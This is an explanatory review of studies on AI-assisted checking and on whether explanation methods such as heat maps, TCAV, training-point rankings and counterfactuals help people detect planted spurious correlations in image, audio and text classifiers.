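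Tufano and colleagues recommend showing people an AI review only after they have finished their own. But in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though they worried about false positives.

Those worries have some basis. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 real code changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements but found only 10% of the problems that people had reported. About 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems, so a reviewer would have had to read and reject the rest. Today's models are much stronger than ChatGPT-4, so these rates probably don't describe current critics.

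Critics can also miss bad reasoning. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) found that inserting faulty logic into papers had no significant effect on AI-written reviews. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI review systems did relatively poorly at finding planted contradictions, even though human raters thought that about a third of a sample of these contradictions fitted badly with the surrounding sentences.

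### Helping people check, or checking for them

The developers who received a complete list of flaws usually reported all of them. This shows that they accepted correct comments, but is only weak evidence that they understood the code. To find out whether an aid has improved someone's own checking, researchers need to see how that person does when the aid is wrong or incomplete.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The errors were Gemini's own rather than planted, and the main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Without help, people were correct 71.3% of the time on sentences the fact-checker got right and 61.5% of the time on those it got wrong.

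When people saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, those figures were 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Both were higher than what people managed alone, but only the first increase was significant, so the evidence did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised the first figure to about 85% but pushed the second significantly below what people managed alone. People could copy the verdict instead of deciding for themselves what the evidence meant.

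These benefits disappeared with practice. In a later round, when unaided raters had become more accurate, the evidence made no significant difference, and a version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate overall.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found a similar pattern when people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, where it was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts and asking people to answer the parts the AI was unsure of helped with several kinds of factual and reading questions, but not with judging whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers think the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether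 anyone in it was being deceptive.

People who rely on an AI checker also have to catch the checker's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d' of about 1.1.

By this standard, the interactive formats are the most promising way to help people check explanations themselves, because they gave no hint about which step was wrong. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether students who had used the graph were later better at checking a plain chain of thought. A useful test of tools that mark errors would be to plant two errors in each explanation, have the tool mark only one, and compare how often people find the other with and without the tool.

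## How is a bug planted in a model, and how do researchers know it is there?

Someone who alters step 3 of a worked solution can see the error on the page. Planting a bug in a model is less direct. Researchers can change the data that a model learns from, but the model may not learn the rule they intended, so they also need to confirm that the trained model has the defect. Otherwise, when an explanation shows nothing wrong, they can't tell whether it failed to reveal a bug or the model had none.

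### A hospital tag on a hand X-ray

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted bugs in models that estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, a task radiologists do routinely. The training data had about 12,000 images in five groups, from infancy to post-puberty.

The researchers pasted a hospital tag, "MGH", onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty group, then trained a model on the altered images in the ordinary way, without directing it to use the tag. The tag identified the group perfectly and is much easier to recognize than the state of a child's finger joints, so a model trained to reduce its errors will usually learn to rely on it. High accuracy on more images tagged the same way wouldn't reveal this, because the tag identifies the group in those images too.

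To confirm the bug, the researchers start with X-rays that have no tag and that the model puts in some other age group. They paste the tag on and see how many of these X-rays the model now calls pre-puberty. That share is the spurious score:

S = P( f(x with tag) = pre-puberty | f(x) ≠ pre-puberty )

Here f(x) is the group the model chooses for X-ray x, and the upright bar means "given that". Suppose a model sees 200 untagged X-rays and puts 160 of them outside the pre-puberty group. If adding the tag moves 150 of those 160 into the pre-puberty group, the score is 150/160, or about 0.94. The other 40 don't count because the model had already put them in the pre-puberty group.

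Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of their planted signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every group they tested. A "normal" model could still rely on something that nobody thought to test. The cut-offs also leave out models that follow a planted signal only some of the time. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) includes such models by adding a colored patch to anywhere from none to all of the training images of dogs, in 17 steps. It then adds the same patch to a picture of a ship to test how readily each model calls the ship a dog.

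Sometimes this check shows that a planted correlation hasn't produced a bug. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained models on sound clips that always paired the target sound with a second one, such as applause with laughter. They counted the shortcut as learned only if the model did significantly worse on clips without the second sound. For liquid sounds paired with a woman's voice, average recall (the share of clips labeled correctly, averaged over target and other clips) fell from 0.85 with the voice to 0.58 without it. For dogs paired with a clock, it was 0.79 with the clock and 0.80 without, so the model showed no sign of having learned to use the clock, and an explanation of it that never mentioned clocks would have been right.

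### Faults in the data, the model or the input

Spurious correlations are one kind of bug among several. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs by where the fault enters and tested about 15 feature attribution methods on examples of each kind.

| Where the fault is | What the researchers did | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (spurious correlation) | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | High importance on the background |
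| Training data (wrong labels) | Swapped the labels on 10% of the bird and dog images | Much the same map for an image whether its label was right or wrong |
| The model | Reset the trained weights to random values, starting from the top layer | Almost no change for some methods |
| The input at test time | Gave models images unlike their training data, such as clothes for a model that had learned digits | Maps that looked much like those from a model trained on clothes |

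*Bugs and results in the 2020 study.*

To confirm the background bug, the researchers gave the model pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals. It sorted 97% of these into "bird" and "dog" by the background alone.

The heat maps did well on this bug and poorly on the others. The most damaging result came from the reset model, where some methods produced the same map after the upper layers lost their weights (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Such a map can't be describing what those layers learned. Guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues used again in 2022, was one of these methods.

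### How the three kinds of explanation work

The 2022 study covered three kinds of post hoc explanation. The first was feature attribution, which included four methods. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a class. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by how far that pixel is from black. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network.

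Concept activation starts with a concept that a person supplies, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and a set of images that contain it. The researchers used a method called TCAV, which records the model's internal activity on those images and on others, and fits a boundary between the two sets. The direction across the boundary represents the concept. TCAV then measures whether shifting the activity in that direction raises the model's score for a class, such as pre-puberty. The method can test only concepts that someone has supplied.

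Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected the model's result on a particular test image. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on the test image would change if a given training image were given more weight in training. If the top-ranked images for a tagged hand all have tags, a reader might suspect that the model relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues computed the rankings on a simpler model trained to imitate the original, so the rankings are approximate.

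### Known bugs, unknown bugs and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures, each of which compares one explanation with another:

- Known-signal detection takes tagged X-rays and a model that relies on the tag. It compares the model's heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high score is good.
- Cause for concern takes X-rays without the tag. It compares the map from a model that relies on the tag with the map from a normal model. A high score is bad, because someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks at ordinary X-rays would see nothing unusual.
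- False alarm takes tagged X-rays and compares the same two models. A high score is again bad, because the map looks the same whether or not the model uses the tag. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal tag-only map.

The researchers compare heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

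| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

*Results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.*

The first row shows that the maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation looks best here but has the worst score in every other row. A method that draws almost the same picture for any model would produce this pattern, and the reset-weights test had already suggested that guided backpropagation does this.

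Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that heat maps give no warning of an unknown signal. The scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper counts as weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed on ordinary X-rays. But two normal models might differ just as much, and the paper doesn't give a figure for that comparison. A better argument for the conclusion is that an untagged X-ray contains no tag for a map to highlight. An auditor also usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

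Concept activation (TCAV) gave a similar result on a different test. The concept scores of the spurious and normal models differed significantly when the tag was among the supplied concepts, but the researchers found no significant difference when only the anatomical concepts were available. This fits the way TCAV works, though it doesn't prove that the scores were the same. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

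### Why heat maps highlight a tag that the model ignores

The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where models with spurious scores below 0.1 still produced maps that resembled the tag-only map. On photographs of dogs, the gradient maps of models that did not rely on the tag matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of models that did (0.71).

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. When the watermark stopped being informative, the area under the ROC curve for the first group of models fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which showed that they had learned to use it.

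The researchers then ran five attribution methods on the same test images with and without the watermark. When the watermark was there, the methods gave its area about twice the average importance, even in models trained without watermarks. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a clue or noise in training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any model, produced similar pictures.

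So the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. This can happen with Integrated Gradients, for example, because its formula multiplies by a pixel's distance from black, which gives a bright tag a larger multiplier than the dark background of an X-ray. Clark and colleagues tested this kind of effect by reversing the color code so that bright pixels had low numbers. The pictures contained the same information and the models performed about as well, but with several methods the watermark now generally lowered the importance of its area.

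These highlights may still be partly accurate. The models that had never seen a watermark in training did slightly worse when half of the test images had one than when none did (0.87 compared with 0.90), so the watermark had some effect. Similarly, a tag could slightly shift a normal model's scores without changing the age group it chooses. A feature attribution is supposed to show influence of any kind, so an auditor can't take it alone as evidence that the model learned a shortcut. *Feature salience* still gives a strong reason for doubt, since the maps barely distinguished a clue from noise.

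Other researchers now test for this error directly. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) adds a bright pixel to images, or a word such as "peach" to sentences, only after training. An explanation that highlights the pixel or the word therefore points to something the model could not have learned as a clue.

### Why blur was harder to find

Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blurred background in place of the tag. For the hand X-rays, the heat maps' known-signal scores dropped to between 0.13 and 0.21, so they failed even when the researchers knew where to look. (The paper's appendix also gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of the failure is uncertain.)

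We should expect this if heat maps follow salient features, because a tag adds sharp edges and blurring removes them. With blur, even a map that correctly highlighted the whole background would show only that the background mattered. The reader would still have to guess that the reason was its sharpness and not something in it.

TCAV performed poorly on blur even when the researchers supplied it as a concept. They also tried a related method that uses segments of the images as concepts, so nobody has to name them. This method isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested, and was ineffective for blur and for a planted pattern of stripes.

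Training-point ranking worked better. For all three signals, when the test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. But someone has to choose a blurred test image and then notice that the top-ranked images are also blurred. A reader who checks only whether those images belong to the right age group could be falsely reassured. The blurred training images all come from one group, so a model that relies on blur can appear to find sensible matches.

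### Information that a person may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some post hoc explanations do contain evidence of unknown spurious correlations. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a spurious or a clean model.

For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models to recognize simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 50% is no better than guessing and means that the classifier found nothing useful in the explanations.

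In theory, a classifier's error can measure how much the two sets of explanations differ. The best possible classifier would have an average error, in bits, of 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sets. This divergence is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. Real classifiers are not this good, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
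|---|---|---|
| Heat map (Integrated Gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

*Explainer Divergence Scores across three planted signals: a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.*

A common scale for every kind of explanation is an advantage, because the 2022 measures for heat maps, concepts and training images aren't comparable with one another. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the older measures can miss a total failure. They created heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, where a perfect method scored 1. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for two images of random noise. The index probably depends a lot on how each team scaled its maps, which is another reason not to rely heavily on a single value.

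The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned with an auditor who has one model and doesn't know what might be wrong with it. The classifier had labeled explanations from 140 models, and the 70 spurious models all had the bug that it would meet in the test. The bug was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier, and an auditor with that many examples of it would have little need for the explanation.

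The classifier may also have learned to recognize something other than the bug. On the 3D shapes, it was at least 98% accurate on heat maps of images that had no planted signal and came from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of a problem in these maps. Training on altered data may leave a general trace in a model's heat maps, and the classifier could detect that trace without showing what the model relies on. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models with a planted square and test it on models with a planted stripe.

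### Newer methods

A useful audit has to name the problem. In each sound clip, Bolaños and colleagues first find the moments that most affect the classifier's output and silence the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what is left, and a language model picks out descriptions that recur across 30 clips. The method keeps a description if at least three of the six models agree on it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) had earlier tested this kind of explanation, which identifies the most influential moments, on a model trained with coughs added to happy speech.

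The method works without anyone suggesting the shortcut in advance. It identified three of the four shortcuts the models had learned: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind in the bird clips, it produced only "continuous sound", which might or might not lead someone to the wind. The dog clips contained a clock, but the model had ignored it, and the method's output didn't include it.

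None of the planted sounds appeared in the descriptions for clean models. This is limited evidence that the method avoids false alarms, because those descriptions apparently came from clips without the planted sounds. The clean applause model also produced "beep" and "explosion", which an auditor would have had to investigate. The beep may have been music that the method had cut short.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on false alarms. Many concept methods test whether a concept is detectable in a model's internal activity, but a model can register a timestamp in a photograph without using it. A concept can also look important only because it correlates with the diagnosis in the particular images an auditor uses. ICON analyzes all the supplied concepts and the diagnosis together, and credits a concept only with variation that a stronger one doesn't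 already explain.

Rane and colleagues added a microscope-lens effect to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and trained ten models. The importance ICON assigned to the effect rose from about 0% to 43% as the models relied on it more. They then tested the clean model on images in which the effect often accompanied melanoma. ICON's figure stayed below 1%, but a standard probe assigned the effect up to 12% of the total importance, and two TCAV-style methods still gave it high scores. So TCAV, which raised few false alarms on the hand X-rays, may raise more when the concept and the diagnosis occur together in the test images.

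Like TCAV, ICON needs a list of concepts. It measures how much of the model's activity the list fails to explain, which can warn an auditor that something is missing but doesn't identify what. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many separate features, don't need a list. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often fail on data unlike the training data, and that current methods still have significant difficulty detecting spurious correlations.

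Some researchers build the explanation into the model instead. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a model that produces an overall picture of what it associates with each diagnosis. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to training X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the model's picture for that diagnosis clearly showed the text. They could see it without picking out a tagged X-ray, but they already knew what they had planted.

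*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies the same kind of check as the spurious score to shortcuts that nobody planted. A language model reads training examples and proposes suspicious patterns, such as the word "never", which is common in sentence pairs labeled as contradictions. After statistical filtering, another language model removes the pattern while trying to keep the meaning. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label drops significantly, the researchers count the pattern as one the classifier uses. This test confirmed nine of ten patterns for a BERT classifier, six for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same data, and none for classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. The edits can confirm a suspected shortcut, but with natural data nobody knows how many others the method missed.

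## Do explanations help people find a bug they were not told about?

In some experiments, explanations helped people find bugs they were not told about, mostly when the bug was easy to see and people were looking at examples that exposed it. In other experiments, explanations made little difference, and in one series they made people worse at correcting a model's mistakes.

### Snow behind the wolves

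The best-known success involves photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a feature attribution method called LIME and planted a bug to test it. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, grays out many random selections of patches, and records the model's score each time. It then fits a simple formula to those scores:

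score ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is gray, and wᵢ is that patch's weight. Altered copies closer to the original photograph count more in the fit. The viewer sees the patches with the largest weights, and the rest of the picture is gray.

The researchers planted the bug by training the model on 20 photographs in which every wolf was on snow and no husky was. They then tested it on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

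Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the model's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the model had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw LIME's explanations of the ten predictions and answered the same questions again.

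| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Did not trust the model | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

*Results of the husky-and-wolf experiment.*

The number of students who mentioned the snow more than doubled after they saw the explanations. Trust changed less because most students already distrusted the model. At least five of them had distrusted it without mentioning the snow, and its two mistakes in ten may have been reason enough. After the explanations, at least one student mentioned the snow but still trusted the model, so finding a bug didn't always lead students to reject the model.

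The experiment had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, especially after the researchers had asked how the model worked. The experiment also had no sound model for comparison, so we don't know the false-alarm rate.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes later experiments that used the husky-and-wolf setup with a better control. People studied a model's predictions with explanations, then tried to predict its decisions. One group got uninformative explanations, to check whether any explanation would help by making people pay more attention. These made people worse at predicting the model, so extra attention alone probably doesn't account for the benefits of real explanations.

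### Dogs on matching backgrounds

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues that tested heat maps on several kinds of bug also tested the heat maps on people. The researchers recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Each played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's labels and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

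The model with the planted bug had learned to identify ten dog breeds from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The researchers kept these backgrounds in the test photographs, so people would have seen little sign of a problem in the model's labels.

| Heat map | Average rating of sound model | Average rating of model with background bug |
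|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

*Ratings in the 2020 study.*

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the model's predictions and failed to identify defective models from the heat maps. This conclusion fits the results for three of the four defects well. When the model had been trained on random labels, had lost the weights of its top layer, or was classifying unfamiliar breeds, its predictions were visibly wrong, and participants rejected it for that reason.

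For the background bug, by contrast, most participants shown each type of heat map explained their rating by saying that the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. They rated the buggy model at least 1.5 points below the sound one with two of the three methods, but slightly above it with Integrated Gradients. Two of the methods therefore seem to have helped, although some participants still recommended the buggy model.

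It is unclear how much the heat maps helped, because every participant saw them. Some people might have noticed from the photographs alone that every beagle was in a canyon. Each participant also judged several models and could compare them, which someone auditing a single model couldn't do.

### A larger study with blinded participants

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people discover a bug or only confirm one they already suspect. About a quarter of the 200 participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the subject. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals and told the others, the "blinded" group, nothing about them.

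All participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment, again from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the predictions. Others also saw a SmoothGrad heat map, concept scores from TCAV, or the training images that had most influenced each prediction.

| Shown with the predictions | Blinded: sound model | Blinded: buggy model | Told: sound model | Told: buggy model |
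|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median recommendations in the 2022 study.*

Each kind of explanation lowered the blinded participants' median rating of the buggy model from 4 to 3, and all three effects were statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical blinded participant was undecided. Only participants who knew about possible spurious signals and saw concept scores gave the model a median rating below 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for detecting a spurious signal the user doesn't know about.

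Influential training images lowered the sound model's rating to 3 as well, so they seem to have made people less enthusiastic about any model. Heat maps and concept scores left its rating at 4, so these two gave blinded participants some ability to tell the models apart.

Telling people about spurious signals didn't widen that gap. With concept scores, it lowered the ratings of both models by a point. On these medians, the information made people stricter but no better at telling the models apart.

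However, medians on a five-point scale can hide differences in the ratings. Blinded participants gave the sound model a median rating of 4 both with a heat map and with no explanation, yet the paper marks the heat-map condition as significantly different. Similarly, a one-point gap between medians could reflect a large or small change in people's ratings.

A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone found the bug. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A participant in the 2022 study could therefore have found the spurious signal and still recommended the model. Another could have given a low rating because the heat map looked confusing.

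### Clinicians and a biased diagnosis

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps on people doing their ordinary work. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

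Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, and the group's accuracy on these was 73.0%. They then judged six cases with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models with a deliberate bias. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
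| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

*Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline.*

The biased predictions did a lot of harm, and the heat maps didn't clearly reduce it. The two groups differed by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps could have made the harm slightly worse or undone more than half of it. Even at the favorable end of that interval, the clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than they did without AI.

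Heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model and about 2 points with the biased one. We would expect a much larger difference if the heat maps had let many clinicians recognize that the model was biased, so there is little sign that they did.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in those patients.

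To find that bug, a clinician had to notice that the bright areas were bone, connect low bone density with old age, and suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut. That takes more work than seeing that a model has highlighted snow. The clinicians also had to spot a pattern from only three biased cases, mixed with cases from a model that worked properly.

The experiment measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians noticed something odd. A clinician could have found a heat map strange and still let the prediction influence the diagnosis. For a patient, though, the diagnosis matters more than whether the clinician doubted the model.

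### Visible workings and missed mistakes

Some models are simple enough that people can be shown exactly how they work without a separate explanation method. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature.

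Some participants could see these amounts, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the model's predicted price. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions.

The model's flaw came from ordinary training and wasn't planted. The model didn't account for whether an apartment had a sensible number of bathrooms for its bedrooms. The researchers exploited this by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price.

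In the first experiment, people who could see how a two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its prices. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's workings stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. The results were the same in the second experiment, which used prices scaled down to typical US levels. People can therefore understand a model well enough to predict it and still be worse at correcting its mistake, which matters for any test of understanding.

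Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. The results of the third experiment fit this explanation. Participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw a model, and those who could then see how the model worked did no worse than those who couldn't.

The first two results had another possible cause. Participants had to guess the model's price estimate before giving their own, and those who could see its workings would have guessed high. They may then have stayed near that guess. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but people who could see the workings still corrected the model less. The gap disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

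That result supports the idea that people had overlooked the bathrooms. If they had noticed the problem but trusted the visible formula anyway, pointing it out should have made less difference. The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them and having people make their own estimate first.

### Explanations that exposed a bias

Ribeiro and colleagues also had some success with a bug that nobody had planted. They trained a classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from those about atheism. It was 94% accurate on test messages, but explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

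The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these words. It was less accurate than the original on the test messages (88.6%) but more accurate on websites about the two subjects (69.0%, compared with 57.3%). Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. Online workers without particular expertise in machine learning compared explanations from the two side by side and were good at picking the one that would work better in the real world.

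This was easier than finding a bug in a single model, because the workers knew they had to choose between two. It also helped that the explanations consisted of words, since it is easy to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. In another experiment, workers saw only the worse classifier's explanations and marked words to remove. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes of a person's time in total and made the classifier much more accurate on the websites.

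Sixt and colleagues asked participants about the bias directly, which avoids the problem with recommendations. They created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They made color and block shape correlate with the type of animal, but kept background and posture unrelated to it.

To check what the model had learned, they changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on its score. Changing the color or shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background sometimes affected it but in no consistent direction.

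Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model. They used one of three displays:

- A grid showed 50 pictures sorted by the model's prediction and its certainty, with no other explanation.
- Counterfactuals showed how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer.
- Automatically discovered concepts showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions that the model treated as similar.

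| Attribute and correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position: relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Color: relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape: relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background: irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture: irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

*Correct answers in Sixt and colleagues' main study, from the 192 participants left after exclusions.*

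Counterfactuals helped people find the color bias, which was the harder of the two planted biases to see in the grid. They also led more people to wrongly blame the background. Pooling the relevant and irrelevant attributes gives a d' of about 2.0 for counterfactuals and 1.8 for the grid, with criteria of about −0.3 and 0.1. So counterfactuals mainly made people more willing to call an attribute relevant, and overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher than with the grid.

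The explanations partly caused the false alarms. When the method altered an animal to change the model's answer, it also changed the background color very slightly. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered.

Participants who were shown the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. They expected a relevant attribute to have its own highlight, but the method often highlighted the whole animal. This result doesn't apply to every concept-based method. TCAV, which did best among informed participants in the 2022 study, uses concepts that people have chosen and named, whereas these participants had to work out for themselves what each group of pictures had in common.

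The plain grid did surprisingly well. People outside the laboratory also find biases by looking at outputs. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, which users discovered favored white people over people of color. But many participants who used the grid looked for a rule without exceptions. They reasoned that color couldn't matter if both animals came in both colors, and most of them missed the bias because the model had learned only a tendency.

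Researchers are still developing counterfactuals as a way to expose shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model that judges whether people in photographs are smiling. To change the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the counterfactual method made a watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged. A viewer who notices this has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the watermark. But viewers can also overestimate the importance of a change that hardly affects the model, as Sixt and colleagues' background problem shows.

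Recent evidence from medicine is broader but less direct, since most of it wasn't about finding planted bugs. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations based on examples or concepts were associated with better results on both subjective and objective measures. Attribution maps more often improved clinicians' impressions, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile".

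### Why the results differ

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. The methods helped people understand a model much more in some scenarios than in others.

Whether people find a bug depends partly on whether the explanation can show it. A heat map highlights regions of an image, so it works best when the feature the model wrongly relies on has its own region. If a model recognizes wolves by the snow around them, a viewer can see that the heat map highlights the snow and not the animal. But an animal's color and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal doesn't show which of them matters. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit of LIME, which can't use patches of an image to explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

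Explanations that name the suspicious factor avoid this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the number would be easy to catch if "patient ID" appeared in a list of influential factors. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends checking for problems such as a disproportionate influence of age, race or gender. This advice suits a model that receives age as a separate input, but an X-ray has no region labeled "age", so Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps could only highlight visible signs of it.

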